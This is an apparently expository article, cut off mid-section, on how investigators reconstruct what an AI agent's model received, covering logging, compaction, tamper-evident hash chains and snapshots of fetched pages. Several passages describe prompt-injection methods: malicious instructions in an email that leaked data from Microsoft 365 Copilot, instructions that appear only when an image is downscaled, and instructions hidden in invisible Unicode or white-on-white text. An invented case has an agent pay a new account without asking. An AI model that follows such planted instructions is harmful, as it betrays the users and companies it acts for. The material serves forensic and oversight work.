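# Reconstructing what an AI agent saw in its context window

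## What an agent's context contains and why it is usually lost

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. When an agent does harm, investigators want to know exactly what text and images the model received just before it chose the harmful action. Reconstructing the context means recovering as much of that input as survives. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework for tracing the causes of such incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat the model's complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident. Without them, investigators cannot tell whether an agent disregarded an instruction or its model never received it.

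### Tokens, calls and the agent loop

A language model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that software turns into numbers. Images count in tokens too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses such a model. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and sends everything to the model in one call. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command and report the result. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the earlier input and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool request. A single user request can set off hundreds of calls before then.

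The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI's interface lets a harness refer to a stored response instead, but Codex doesn't use that option, partly to serve customers who have arranged for OpenAI to store none of their data. Bolin notes that each new input in a Codex session normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, because an unchanged beginning lets the provider reuse earlier computation. Investigators can therefore recover earlier requests from a saved copy of a late one, as long as nothing has rewritten the history in between.

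Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text and images, counted in tokens, that it can take in on one call. The model's output has to fit in the same space. Anthropic, in *Context windows*, likens the window to "working memory", as distinct from the model's training data. Windows are now large. Anthropic (2026) lists its Claude Fable 5.2 model with one million tokens, enough for several long books, but a busy agent can still fill that. The harness or the provider then shortens the history, for instance by compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary or placeholder.

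An investigator needs the assembled context, which is the complete input the model received on one particular call. The context window is only a limit on how large this context can be.

### The layers of the input

Several parties write the assembled context, and no one of them necessarily sees all of it.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's developer, the operator (the company that deploys the agent) or the harness | Standing instructions; the operator's part is the operator prompt |
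| Tool definitions | The harness, the provider or outside tool servers | The name, purpose and input format of each tool |
| Memory files | The user, or the agent in earlier sessions | Preferences, project notes, facts to carry forward |
| User messages | The user | Requests, corrections, attachments |
| Tool outputs | Browsers, file readers, search engines and other tools | Web pages, documents, command results |
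| Earlier replies | The model | Its messages, its tool requests, sometimes its reasoning |
| Summary | The model or the provider | A stand-in for older history after compaction |

The provider's contribution to the context is the easiest to overlook. Bolin explains that in Codex, OpenAI's server writes the system message and decides the order of the first three items in the input, so the user's machine never assembles the final prompt. Anthropic's API also changes some requests after they arrive. For Claude Sonnet 5 and a few other models, it inserts a line giving the total token budget, then a running count after each tool call. For older Opus and Sonnet models and every Haiku model, it removes reasoning from earlier turns. Even a perfect log of what the harness sent can therefore differ from what the model received.

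The harness also leaves material out of the context. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. According to *Context*, a page of its documentation, OpenClaw rebuilds the system prompt on each run and inserts a fixed set of files about the agent and its user. By default, it truncates each file at 12,000 characters and limits the files to 60,000 characters in total, so someone reading a file on disk may see an instruction that never reached the model. For skills, the files that teach the agent particular tasks, OpenClaw includes only a name, a description and a location, and the model has to open the file to get the rest. OpenClaw also removes certain slash commands from the user's messages before passing them to the model.

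### Source, tool output, transcript and context

When an agent opens a web page, the source is the page as it stood on the website's server at that moment. The tool output is whatever the browser tool returned to the harness, which might be the visible text without the images, or only the first part of a long page. The transcript is the stored record of the session's messages and tool calls. The assembled context is what the model received, and only it could have directly shaped the model's choice. People often confuse these four, usually by opening the transcript (or worse, the live page) and mistaking it for the context.

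Each step can lose or change something. The page may change after the agent visits it, and a website can serve different versions to different visitors. The harness may also drop part of a tool's output before it reaches the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness left out some of the error messages in the terminal.

The gap between transcript and context is harder to notice because the transcript looks complete. OpenClaw's *Session pruning* describes how the software trims old tool outputs to save space. When pruning runs on the user's machine, it starts once the context is roughly 30% full and a timer has expired. It then cuts any eligible output longer than 4,000 characters down to its first and last 1,500. If the context is still about half full and enough old output remains, it replaces those outputs with a short placeholder.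 The original text stays in the transcript. When the user connects directly to Anthropic with an API key, Anthropic's server clears old outputs before the model receives anything, and the local history also keeps the full text. An investigator who finds a full page in the transcript therefore knows that the tool returned it, but not whether the model still had it twenty calls later.

Transcripts can also omit parts of the context. System prompts and tool definitions are not messages in the conversation, and a harness may send them on every call without saving them in the session record.

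### What one agent left on disk

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much of this survives. They installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a Linux virtual machine, took it through a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created or changed. They also read the source code and checked what they recovered against the inputs they had given.

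OpenClaw's transcripts held user messages, tool calls with their results, any reasoning the model provider returned, and entries marking each compaction. But OpenClaw did not store the assembled context persistently. The closest record was a report listing which files had gone into the system prompt and how many characters of each. That report could be missing or describe only the latest state, and it did not preserve the full tool descriptions. Gruber and Hilgert could recover old versions of some memory files from the agent's read and edit operations, but this method misses any change a user made directly in a text editor.

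In the study's experiments, the same request to set a reminder sometimes led the agent to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a notes file, depending on the missing context. The study shows that an ordinary disk examination of the tested version would not have recovered that context. It covers only one system and did not examine main memory or network traffic, where the context might still have been recoverable.

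Current versions of the software now include a recorder, on by default, that captures the prompt, system prompt and tool definitions sent to the model, according to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*. This is an improvement, but the recorder has limits that would hamper an investigation. It keeps only 10 MiB per session, discarding the oldest events to make room for new ones. It deletes complete runs after 14 days, or sooner if total storage exceeds its target. It truncates very long text, and a user can switch it off with one setting. It also runs on the user's side, so it can't be expected to capture text that a provider adds or removes after the request arrives.

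### Why so few operators keep it

An agent's context is usually lost partly because saving every input in full means storing the same early messages again for each call. If each call adds *t* tokens and the harness resends the whole history, the inputs over *n* calls total *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. An agent that makes 100 calls and adds 2,000 tokens each time ends with a history of 200,000 tokens, but its inputs total about 10 million.

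Privacy is another reason not to keep an agent's context. The inputs contain customers' emails, documents and account details, and OpenClaw by default leaves prompt text, responses, tool inputs and tool outputs out of the monitoring data it exports. Providers may keep copies for a time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally store nothing. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. This is sensible, but it helps only if someone notices the harm before the initial period ends.

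### What vanishes first, and who can reach it

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility: they collect first whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose one for AI systems. From most to least volatile, it runs:

1. Accelerator memory, the model's working state on the processing chips
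2. The assembled context
3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit
4. The harness's and server's state in ordinary memory
5. Request and response logs
6. Document stores that the agent searches
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory
8. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced
9. Training data and the history of how the model was made

Accelerator memory comes first in the ranking because the chips may overwrite it within a single request, and current tools mostly cannot recover it. The assembled context comes second because it is normally gone when the request ends, unless someone logged it or intercepted it on the way to the model. The ranking is based on argument rather than measured decay times, and the distinction between second and third place seems small, since a proxy that captures a request in transit has captured most of the context. Reconstruction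 is possible because pieces of the context also appear in sources lower in the ranking, in logs, document stores and action records.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access covers the model's weights, training data and development process, and typically belongs to the developer. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores and tool records, but not the model's internals. A company that runs an agent on somebody else's model usually has this level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and outward behavior, which is often all an outside regulator has at first. They acknowledge that real cases fit these categories less neatly, and that someone may have the logs but not the system prompt. With Codex, for example, a company can hold every file on its own machines and still lack the message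 that OpenAI's server added.

They also point out that the evidence that decays fastest usually survives only if someone set up logging beforehand. The provider keeps the most durable evidence, the weights and training data, so whoever first notices the harm may have neither kind.

### The payment case

The payment case, an invented example, combines these difficulties. A user tells an accounts agent to ask before paying any account that is not on the approved list. On call 12, at 14:05, the agent reads a supplier's payment page. After call 31, the harness compacts the history. On call 34, the agent pays 18,400 euros to a new account without asking. When investigators later open the supplier's page, it shows a different account number.

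It would be easy to conclude that the model invented the number and ignored the user. The evidence so far supports neither claim, because four things remain unknown:

1. What page text arrived on call 12? The supplier may have changed the page since 14:05, or the website may have served the agent something that the investigators' browser does not get.
2. Was that text still in the context on call 34? By then the model may have had the full page, a summary that mentioned an account number, or nothing from the page at all.
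3. Was the user's instruction still there? If it was, the model acted against a rule in its own input. If compaction had removed it, the model paid without the rule in front of it, and the fault lies at least partly in how the harness manages history.
4. What did the hidden prompts say? The user never saw the system prompt or the operator prompt, and either could have told the agent to settle invoices without stopping for confirmation.

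## Choosing what to record on every model call

Most of the open questions in the payment case would have quick answers if the company running the agent had saved the model's input on calls 12 and 34. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide before it runs where to record, what each record should hold and how to store it.

### Where to record

A company can record calls inside the harness or at a gateway, which is a server that relays requests from harnesses to model providers. The provider may also keep its own records.

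| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool outputs before trimming, memory files, actions on the local machine | Later edits by a gateway or the provider |
| Gateway | Requests and responses as they cross the network, for every agent that uses it | Text the harness dropped earlier, calls that bypass the gateway, edits by the provider |
| Provider | The final input, including the provider's own additions and removals | Events on the company's machines |

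The logging built into a harness can leave out a lot. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, hides the text of prompts and tool content in the data it exports unless someone enables it. Even then, Claude Code cuts long values at 60 KB by default, records no output for a file read that returns an image or a PDF, and doesn't record a web page that arrives after the fetch has moved to the background. An accounts agent logged this way would have no record of its PDF invoices, which an investigator would probably ask for first. Coralogix, a monitoring company, describes a separate beta setting that logs each call's full request and response. This is much closer to what an investigator needs, but it is also off by default.

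Logging also has to stay on. A settings file in a code repository can turn off Claude Code's log export unless a higher-priority setting prevents it, so a company should enable export in the settings its administrators control.

A gateway can record requests without relying on the harness's logging, but it can also edit them. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes how one gateway handles a harness's instruction to clear old tool results. For requests to Anthropic, LiteLLM forwards the instruction and Anthropic carries it out. For many other providers, LiteLLM clears the results itself, and it can also have a model summarize the history and insert the summary at the front of the system prompt. A log written before those edits contains a request that the provider never received. The gateway should therefore log the request after its last edit. Also keeping the request as it arrived from the harness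 lets an investigator distinguish the harness's changes from the gateway's.

OpenAI's interface lets a harness send the identifier of a stored response in place of the conversation. The gateway then captures only the identifier, so the harness has to save the text.

Edits that the provider makes after the request arrives are the hardest to capture. For example, Anthropic offers an optional feature that clears old tool results on its server. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the feature by default starts clearing once the input passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with placeholder text. Neither the harness's own history nor the session database of Agno, a framework for building agents, records the clearing.

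Anthropic's response includes only totals for the edits, such as eight tool results and 50,000 tokens cleared. Clearing runs from oldest to newest and skips tools that the request exempts, so an investigator who has the full history, the request's settings and the totals can usually work out which results the model no longer had. In a streamed response, the totals come at the end, so a recorder that stops early misses them.

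One request can also lead to several model calls inside the provider, such as when Anthropic runs web search or another tool on its own servers. The harness gets back a single response with the total usage for those calls, and a recorder outside the provider doesn't capture the input to each one.

Most companies should log the complete request at the last point they control, log tool outputs in the harness, and save everything the provider reports about its edits. Anything the provider adds without reporting will exist only in the provider's records.

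### What to save for each call

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* already defines standard field names for much of the minimum record. The document is part of an open standard for recording how software operates.

| Part of the record | What to save | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact body sent | Text only: `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` |
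| Model | The name requested and the version that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Settings | Temperature (how random the output is), output limit, seed and any others | `gen_ai.request.temperature` and similar |
| Tools | Every tool definition in full | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |
| Items | An ordered list of the pieces of the input, each with its hash | None |
| Context edits | The edits requested and those the provider reports | None |
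| Token counts | The total, with cached tokens listed separately | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and similar |
| Response | The full reply, including tool requests | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Identifiers | Request, response and session identifiers, with times | `gen_ai.response.id`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |

The record should include the exact request body even if the OpenTelemetry fields are filled in. Those fields hold the messages rearranged into a common layout for all providers, but an investigator may need to know exactly what the harness sent.

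The record needs both the model name sent in the request and the one returned in the response, because a harness often sends a general name and the provider chooses the version. In OpenTelemetry's example values, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the response model is `gpt-4-0613`. A company that saved only the requested name could later test the wrong model.

The same token count label can mean different things in different tools. OpenTelemetry's input count includes tokens that the provider reads from its cache, where it keeps earlier computation for reuse, while Claude Code's leaves them out. Recording each type of token separately avoids this confusion, and the counts can later help check a rebuilt context.

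A company would quote the provider's request identifier when asking the provider for its records. A request that times out may never return one, though the provider may still have processed it. Claude Code can attach its own identifier to each request, which is still available after a timeout. Claude Code's event counter restarts when someone resumes a session, so Anthropic advises sorting events by time and using the counter only to break ties.

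Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have documentation of the system and its tools. Adding the harness version to each record is an easy start, since a rule for trimming tool outputs may change between releases.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves off by default

A company can adopt OpenTelemetry and still record none of the text of its model calls. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not capture instructions, messages or outputs unless the user opts in, because this content is large and sensitive. The conventions also recommend against including tool definitions by default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code among the coding assistants that can export OpenTelemetry data. Without content capture, that data covers things like model names, token counts and durations. Turning capture on can add full messages, system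 prompts, tool definitions, and the inputs and outputs of tools. Logging software may also have settings that shorten or filter messages, so the company has to check those too.

For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content of model calls separately and keeping only a reference to it in the trace, the linked record of an agent's operations. Engineers can then study delays and errors in the trace without opening customers' emails, while investigators can follow the reference to a store with stricter access controls.

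A hook, a small piece of code that the company supplies, can do the upload. OpenTelemetry recommends that logging software run the hook on every call, including calls that the tracing system doesn't keep, because monitoring systems often save only a sample of traffic and a harmful call could easily fall outside it. The hook can also change the content before the logging software records it, so it should compute the hashes before making any changes.

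These conventions are still under development. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. Wang also describes an opt-in event that carries content independently of the trace, though not every programming language supports it yet. The version before the move did not specify a format for references to content in outside storage. A company adopting the conventions now should save the version number with its records and document its own reference format.

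### Storing each item once

In four steps, a recorder can avoid saving the same early messages again on every call:

1. Split the input into items, such as the system prompt, each tool definition, each message and each tool output.
2. Compute a hash of each item.
3. Save the item under its hash, unless the store already has it.
4. For the call itself, save only the ordered list of hashes, the settings and a hash of the whole request body.

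To rebuild a call, software looks up each hash in order and joins the items. It then checks the result against the hash of the whole body to confirm that it matches the original exactly.

In the invented payment case, suppose the first call has 12,000 input tokens and each later call adds 5,000, reaching 162,000 at call 31. Those 31 calls average 87,000 tokens and total about 2.70 million. The three much shorter calls after compaction add about 63,000 altogether, for a total of 2.76 million. At four bytes per token, saving every request in full takes about 11 MB.

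The distinct text is far smaller. The first 31 calls contain 162,000 tokens of it, and the summary and new messages after compaction add about 7,000. Storing those 169,000 tokens once takes about 0.68 MB, roughly a sixteenth as much. If the first call has 10 items and each later call up to compaction adds two, the 34 lists hold about 1,300 hashes, which add only 0.04 MB at 32 bytes each. Eleven megabytes is little storage for one run, but a company with a million such runs a year would need 11 terabytes, compared with less than one if it stored each distinct text once.

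Storing each item once saves space only if items stay identical between calls. If the system prompt includes the current time, it gets a new hash on every call, and the store fills up with near-copies. Storing the line that changes separately solves this. For longer documents that change a little at a time, *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store that keeps a full copy of every tenth version and only the differences in between. However, one damaged difference file makes the versions after it unreadable up to the next full copy. Similarly, if each item is stored once, losing the only copy of a system prompt damages the record of every call that used it. Backups are therefore more important with either method than with full copies.

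### Showing that nobody changed the record

The company that ran the agent usually holds the logs and may be liable for the harm, so outsiders will want some assurance that nobody edited the logs afterwards.

ContextNest is an open design for stores of documents that agents read from, and its method for protecting document histories would work for model calls too. Each new entry gets a chain hash, computed with the standard SHA-256 function from the previous entry's chain hash and the new entry's own details:

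chain hash *n* = SHA-256(chain hash *n*−1 : content hash *n* : version *n* : editor *n* : time *n*)

Every chain hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. If somebody alters only the entry for call 12, verification fails from that call onward.

Chaining catches a careless edit, but a person who can write to the whole store can alter call 12, recompute every later hash and leave a chain that still verifies. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access can change both content and hashes, yet they list such people in their threat model as adversaries the design defeats. They rely partly on a log of checkpoints, each holding the current chain hash of every published document, so a forger would have to rewrite many histories consistently. This barrier seems weak, because software can do the rewriting and ContextNest can regenerate the checkpoint log from the document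 histories. They have planned a test of tamper detection but not yet run it. They expect to catch five of six kinds of attack by construction. Their prediction leaves out the sixth, a coordinated edit that stays consistent across documents.

The remedy is to put a copy of the latest chain hash where the company can't change it. An outside timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, and since the hash depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers them all. A forger would then need a different history with the same hash, which is not feasible with SHA-256. The signature proves only that the records existed by that time. If the service signs at 15:00, someone could have altered the 14:05 record of call 12 in the preceding 55 minutes. Frequent timestamps narrow that gap. They also help detect deletion of the newest entries, which the chain alone would not reveal because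 a shortened chain still verifies.

Write-once storage blocks a file from being overwritten or deleted before a set date, even if the recorder saved a password in it by mistake. The right date depends partly on legal retention periods.

These measures protect a record only after the recorder writes it. They can't prove that the recorder logged the true request, that the provider passed the text to the model unchanged, or that every call went through the recorder. Numbering the calls in the harness helps with the last problem, because a gateway log that jumps from call 12 to call 14 is missing a call.

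### Secrets and personal data

Full capture puts passwords, access keys, bank details and private emails in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them. This is a serious objection because the company bears that risk for every record, though most will never be used in an investigation. Wang advises deciding, before turning capture on, who can read the content, where it can go and how long it is kept.

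Sensitive text is often the evidence an investigator needs. Ezell and colleagues cite an attack in which security testers extracted private information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by putting malicious instructions in an email. A log that omitted the text of emails for privacy would not have included the instructions that caused the leak.

Encryption does the least damage to the evidence. The recorder hashes each item and then encrypts it, and investigators can recover the original text, but only as long as someone still has the key. Giving each customer a separate key limits the harm from a stolen one and lets the company erase one customer's data by destroying that customer's key. But the store can then no longer share a single copy of an item between customers, so it needs more space.

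Access limits also keep the text intact, but they can slow an investigation. An investigator who needs approval from the legal department may wait days while other evidence expires, and an outside investigator depends on the company for any access to the store. Agreeing in advance on who can approve access in an emergency is therefore worthwhile.

Redaction removes the sensitive text and hinders an investigator the most. By default, Claude Code records the length of a user prompt but not its words. A better method replaces each secret with a marker and a hash of the original. An investigator can use the hash to test a guess about the text but not to recover it. ContextNest's designers ran into this limit because their log originally kept only a hash of the live data an agent fetched from outside services. They added an option to keep the content as well, for 30 days by default. When ContextNest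 deletes that content, it keeps the hash so that the chain can still be verified. A company could delete personal data from its call records in the same way.

Plain hashes give little protection to short secrets. A nine-digit customer number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the computation, but then only someone with the key can test a guess.

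Suppose the company in the payment case had replaced account numbers with keyed hashes. Investigators could not read the number on the page from call 12, but they could compare its hash with the hash of the account that the agent paid on call 34. A match would make it very unlikely that the model invented the number. The hashes match only if the text is identical, so the recorder should remove spaces from account numbers before hashing them.

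## Keeping pages, documents and tool outputs as the model received them

A log of the complete request preserves the text that a tool returned, but not how the tool produced it. A web page can lose most of its content or gain extra content between the website's server and the model. An investigator therefore needs two copies of each page. One is a snapshot, a stored copy of the item exactly as the model received it, with its time and hash. The other is a raw copy of what the server sent.

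### From the server to the model

A page can go through six steps on its way to the model, although many tools skip some of them.

| Step | What it can remove | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Anything behind a login or over a size limit | An old copy from a cache |
| Running the page's scripts | Text that a script replaces | Text that a script loads |
| Extracting or converting the text | Layout, pictures, styling | Formatting symbols, and text that the styling kept out of sight |
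| Applying a length limit | Everything after the limit | A notice of the cut |
| Reading by a smaller model | Whatever that model leaves out | Its own wording and mistakes |
| Conversion to tokens | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Even the downloaded page can differ from what a person would get. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's WebFetch tool identifies itself to the website and requests Markdown, a plain-text format with simple symbols for headings and links, in preference to HTML, the code that browsers display. A server that supports such requests may send a separate Markdown file, which could be older or shorter than the HTML page without any intent to deceive. A website can also serve agents a different page on purpose. The raw copy should therefore include the request's headers, the lines that identify the tool and list the formats it accepts.

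When a tool caches pages, it may have downloaded a page before the agent's tool call. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes an older version of WebFetch that kept each page for 15 minutes and reused it. With a cache like that, text that an agent read at 14:05 could date from 13:50, so a recorder should save both the download time and the tool call time.

Many pages arrive nearly empty and rely on scripts to load their text. Anthropic's server-side fetch tool, described in *Web fetch tool*, doesn't run scripts. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a project that measures what web tools deliver to models, had Claude fetch a tutorial of this kind. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports that the model received the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu, but none of the code instructions. In another test, with the text limited to 5,000 tokens, the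 page's menus took up the entire limit, and the text broke off mid-link before the tutorial began. Someone reading a log that recorded only whether the fetch succeeded would probably think the model had read the tutorial.

A model's own account of what it received can't replace a snapshot. In the same tests, Claude reported the length of one page as 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, while a script measured 25,925.

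### Why the first and last versions both matter

In the invented payment case, the supplier's server sends 412 kB of HTML on call 12. The browser tool extracts 38,000 characters of text from it and returns only the first 20,000. The model therefore receives the account number, which is at character 17,500, but not the warning at character 26,000 that the supplier never changes its bank details online.

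Investigators with only the raw copy would find the number and the warning, and might conclude that the model ignored the warning. With only the snapshot, they would find no warning and might criticize the supplier for not publishing one. Comparing the two copies shows that the browser tool's length limit removed the warning.

The steps in between matter less if investigators can repeat them. With the raw copy and the same version of the tool, extracting the text again should give the same 38,000 characters. But running scripts again may load newer content, so a recorder should also save the page as it stood when the scripts finished. It should also save the output of any step that a model performs, since the model may word its answer differently the second time.

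Raw copies take up more space. The HTML in the payment case is about 20 times the size of the text that reached the model, though HTML usually compresses well. A company that is short of space could delete raw copies after a month or two and keep the snapshots for longer.

A snapshot from call 12 establishes only what arrived on that call, because the harness may have removed the text before call 34.

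### When a second model reads the page

Some fetch tools don't give the page to the agent's main model. For most pages in Claude Code, the main model sends a question, and a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* describes the older version, which converted the page to Markdown, cut it at 100 KB, and passed the text to a small model with instructions to be concise and to quote no more than 125 characters at a time. Crush, another coding agent, has a similar tool. According to the tool's description on git.secluded.site, the agent should use a plain fetch tool when it needs the content itself.

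Anthropic warns that the reply can omit anything the main model's query didn't cover. If the accounts agent had queried such a tool only for the account number, the reply would probably have left out the supplier's warning even without a length limit.

The recorder then has two assembled contexts to preserve, one for each model. It should save the question, the text that the second model read, that model's name and version, and its answer. If the answer contains an account number that appears nowhere on the page, the second model made the error and the main model only repeated it. An investigator who had only the main model's context could not distinguish this from a page that showed the wrong number.

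Claude Code can hand the fetch to a subagent, a helper with its own context window, and the main conversation gets only the subagent's final answer. The terminal then shows the size of the page but not its text. Claude Code still runs the company's own hooks for WebFetch, so a hook can save what the tool returned, but the company should test how much of the page the hook receives. A gateway that logs every model call would also capture the second model's input, if that call goes through it.

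### Tools that run on the provider's servers

With a hosted tool, the provider runs the search or fetch itself and puts the result straight into the model's context. How much the company can record depends on what the provider sends back.

| Hosted tool | What the company receives | What it can't read or doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic web search | Address, title, age of the page, encrypted text, quotations of up to 150 characters | The full text of the results |
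| Anthropic web fetch | Address, retrieval time, page text or PDF file | The original HTML, the text extracted from a PDF |
| OpenAI web search | The actions taken, usually the queries, citations, a full list of addresses on request | The text of the pages |
| Google URL context | Address, retrieval status, token count | The text of the pages |

Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that, to continue a conversation, the harness sends each block of encrypted text back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and restores the results to the context. If a block is missing or altered, the request fails. A company that saves the blocks therefore has the results but can't read them. During an investigation, it could ask Anthropic to decrypt them, or resend the original conversation to the API so that a model works from the same results. It should test resending early, because old blocks may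 stop working.

Anthropic's fetch tool is much easier to record. Agent Ecosystem Testing took the page text directly from the tool's response for its *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw*. The response also includes a retrieval time, but the tool caches pages, and Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the time given for a cached page is when it was first downloaded. According to Anthropic, developers can turn the cache off in newer versions.

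Both Anthropic tools can also filter what they find. The model writes code that processes the results, and only the code's output enters the context. On two benchmarks, filtering cut input tokens by an average of 24%, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. The model therefore may not have received all of a result that appears in full in the response. The recorder should save the code and whatever output the response includes. Developers can also drop the unfiltered results from the response once the code has used them, which saves some data transfer but destroys the raw copy. A company that expects to investigate its agents should keep the default setting, which includes the unfiltered results.

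OpenAI reports whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for something within a page. Its citations cover only the most relevant pages, but developers can request the address of every page the model consulted. They should do so, because a page can influence an agent without being cited. OpenAI describes how to inspect raw results only for image searches.

Google's tool provides the least, since the page text goes into Gemini's context and not into a field of the response, as Agent Ecosystem Testing notes. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that first looks in a stored index and fetches the live page if the index doesn't have it, but also lists the inability to fetch live pages as a limitation. The response doesn't indicate which source the tool used. For Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, the testers gave an older Gemini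 model the same YouTube address three times and measured 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens. They suspect that the tool switched between a cached copy and a live one.

Where the provider withholds the text, a company can have its own software download the same address at the same moment. This copy is weaker evidence than a snapshot, since the provider may have used a different version. For example, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains by default, so a live copy could contain text that the model never received. The company can roughly check whether the copy matches by using the provider's token count. For an agent that makes payments, it seems better to avoid the problem by using a fetch tool that the company runs itself.

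### Passages from a document store

Many companies let an agent search their internal documents. The search software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A document's name in the log is therefore poor evidence of what the model saw, because the model may have received only three paragraphs of a 90-page manual.

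For each search, the recorder should save the query and the text of every passage that reached the model, along with the passage's rank and the version of the document it came from. It should also save the version of the index, the database being searched. The rank helps because a length limit normally removes the lowest-ranked passages first. The document version matters because an index may hold several versions of the same document. Sulpovar and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated policy because the index contains both the old text and its replacement.

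Repeating the search later may not return the same passages. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries repeatedly against a collection of 1,060 documents. A keyword search returned the same documents every time. A search by meaning, using an approximate method that is faster because it doesn't compare the query with every passage, gave varying results on 80% of the queries. The overlap between two result sets, measured as the number of documents in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.611 and was 0.210 at its lowest. For two sets of ten, that would mean about seven or eight shared documents on average, and three or four in the worst case.

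Sulpovar and colleagues generated the collection artificially and were promoting a store that avoids this problem, so the 80% may not hold elsewhere. But if results vary even occasionally, an investigator can't rely on repeating a search to show what the model received.

### Files read in part and shortened command output

A log entry showing that an agent opened a file doesn't prove that the model received the whole file. By default, Claude Code's file reader returns at most 25,000 tokens per call. If a file exceeds that, the model gets the first part and a notice explaining how to read more. If the file is larger than 256 KB, the model gets an error and has to request a portion. For PDFs longer than ten pages, the reader returns up to 20 pages at a time. When a user mentions a file that the reader can't open, such as an Excel spreadsheet, the model receives only the file's location.

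When an agent reads a file, a useful record includes the text returned, the range of lines or pages, any notice, and a hash of the whole file at that moment. The hash lets investigators check whether a file they find later matches the one the agent opened. This is especially important for coding agents, which often edit files they have just read. Recording the harness version also helps, because newer versions of Claude Code let the model request a large file in one call.

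Command output can be far longer than a file. Claude Code writes a command's output to a working file and by default reads back up to 30,000 characters. If the command succeeds and its output is still too long, the model receives a preview and the location of the working file. Claude Code treats the output of failed commands differently, so the recorder should save whether the command succeeded.

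Other harnesses keep the beginning and end of a long output and cut the middle. Suppose a harness reduces a 60,000-character log to its first and last 10,000 characters, and the only error message is at character 31,000. The model would receive a normal start and finish and might reasonably report that everything had worked. The recorder should save both the shortened text, including any marker at the cut, and the full output. It has to copy the latter promptly, since harnesses often keep it only in a temporary file.

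### Images and text that people can't see

A model may receive an image at a lower resolution than the file on disk. Claude Code resizes and recompresses large images before it sends them, so small print that a person can read in the original may be illegible to the model. Long PDFs can have the same problem, because Claude Code turns their pages into images when it reads a page range.

Resizing an image can also make instructions appear in it. Software may calculate each pixel of the smaller image from only a few pixels of the original, so details that a person overlooks can dominate the result. An attacker could therefore make an image that looks harmless at full size but shows instructions once it is shrunk. An investigator who looked only at the original would not see them.

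The snapshot of an image should therefore be the exact file that the harness sent, after any resizing. The recorder should also keep the original and the name and version of the resizing software, because different programs can produce different resized images from the same original. The provider may shrink the image again after it arrives, in which case the company needs the provider's help to establish the final version. Original uploads may survive without any special recording. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps users' images and voice notes in a separate folder, but those files don't show what size of image the model received.

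Text can also contain invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Many have ordinary uses, such as controlling how letters join in Persian. A model can receive them as tokens, so an attacker can use them to hide instructions in a page or an email that looks harmless.

Web pages offer a simpler way to hide text, such as showing it in white on a white background. A tool that extracts the text may keep the words and discard the color. Agent Ecosystem Testing found no styling code in any page that Anthropic's fetch tool returned. This makes the context cleaner, but neither the model nor an investigator could tell from the snapshot that a sentence had been invisible to human visitors, whereas the raw copy would show this.

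A printout or screenshot loses invisible characters, and software that tidies text may delete them, so the recorder has to save the original data before any cleaning. Investigators should open the text in a program that lists each character's numeric code. If the characters are in the raw copy but not in the snapshot of the model's input, some step removed them before the text reached the model, and they can't have influenced its choice on that call.

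### Choosing an archive format

A company can store a web page in several formats, and each supports different conclusions.

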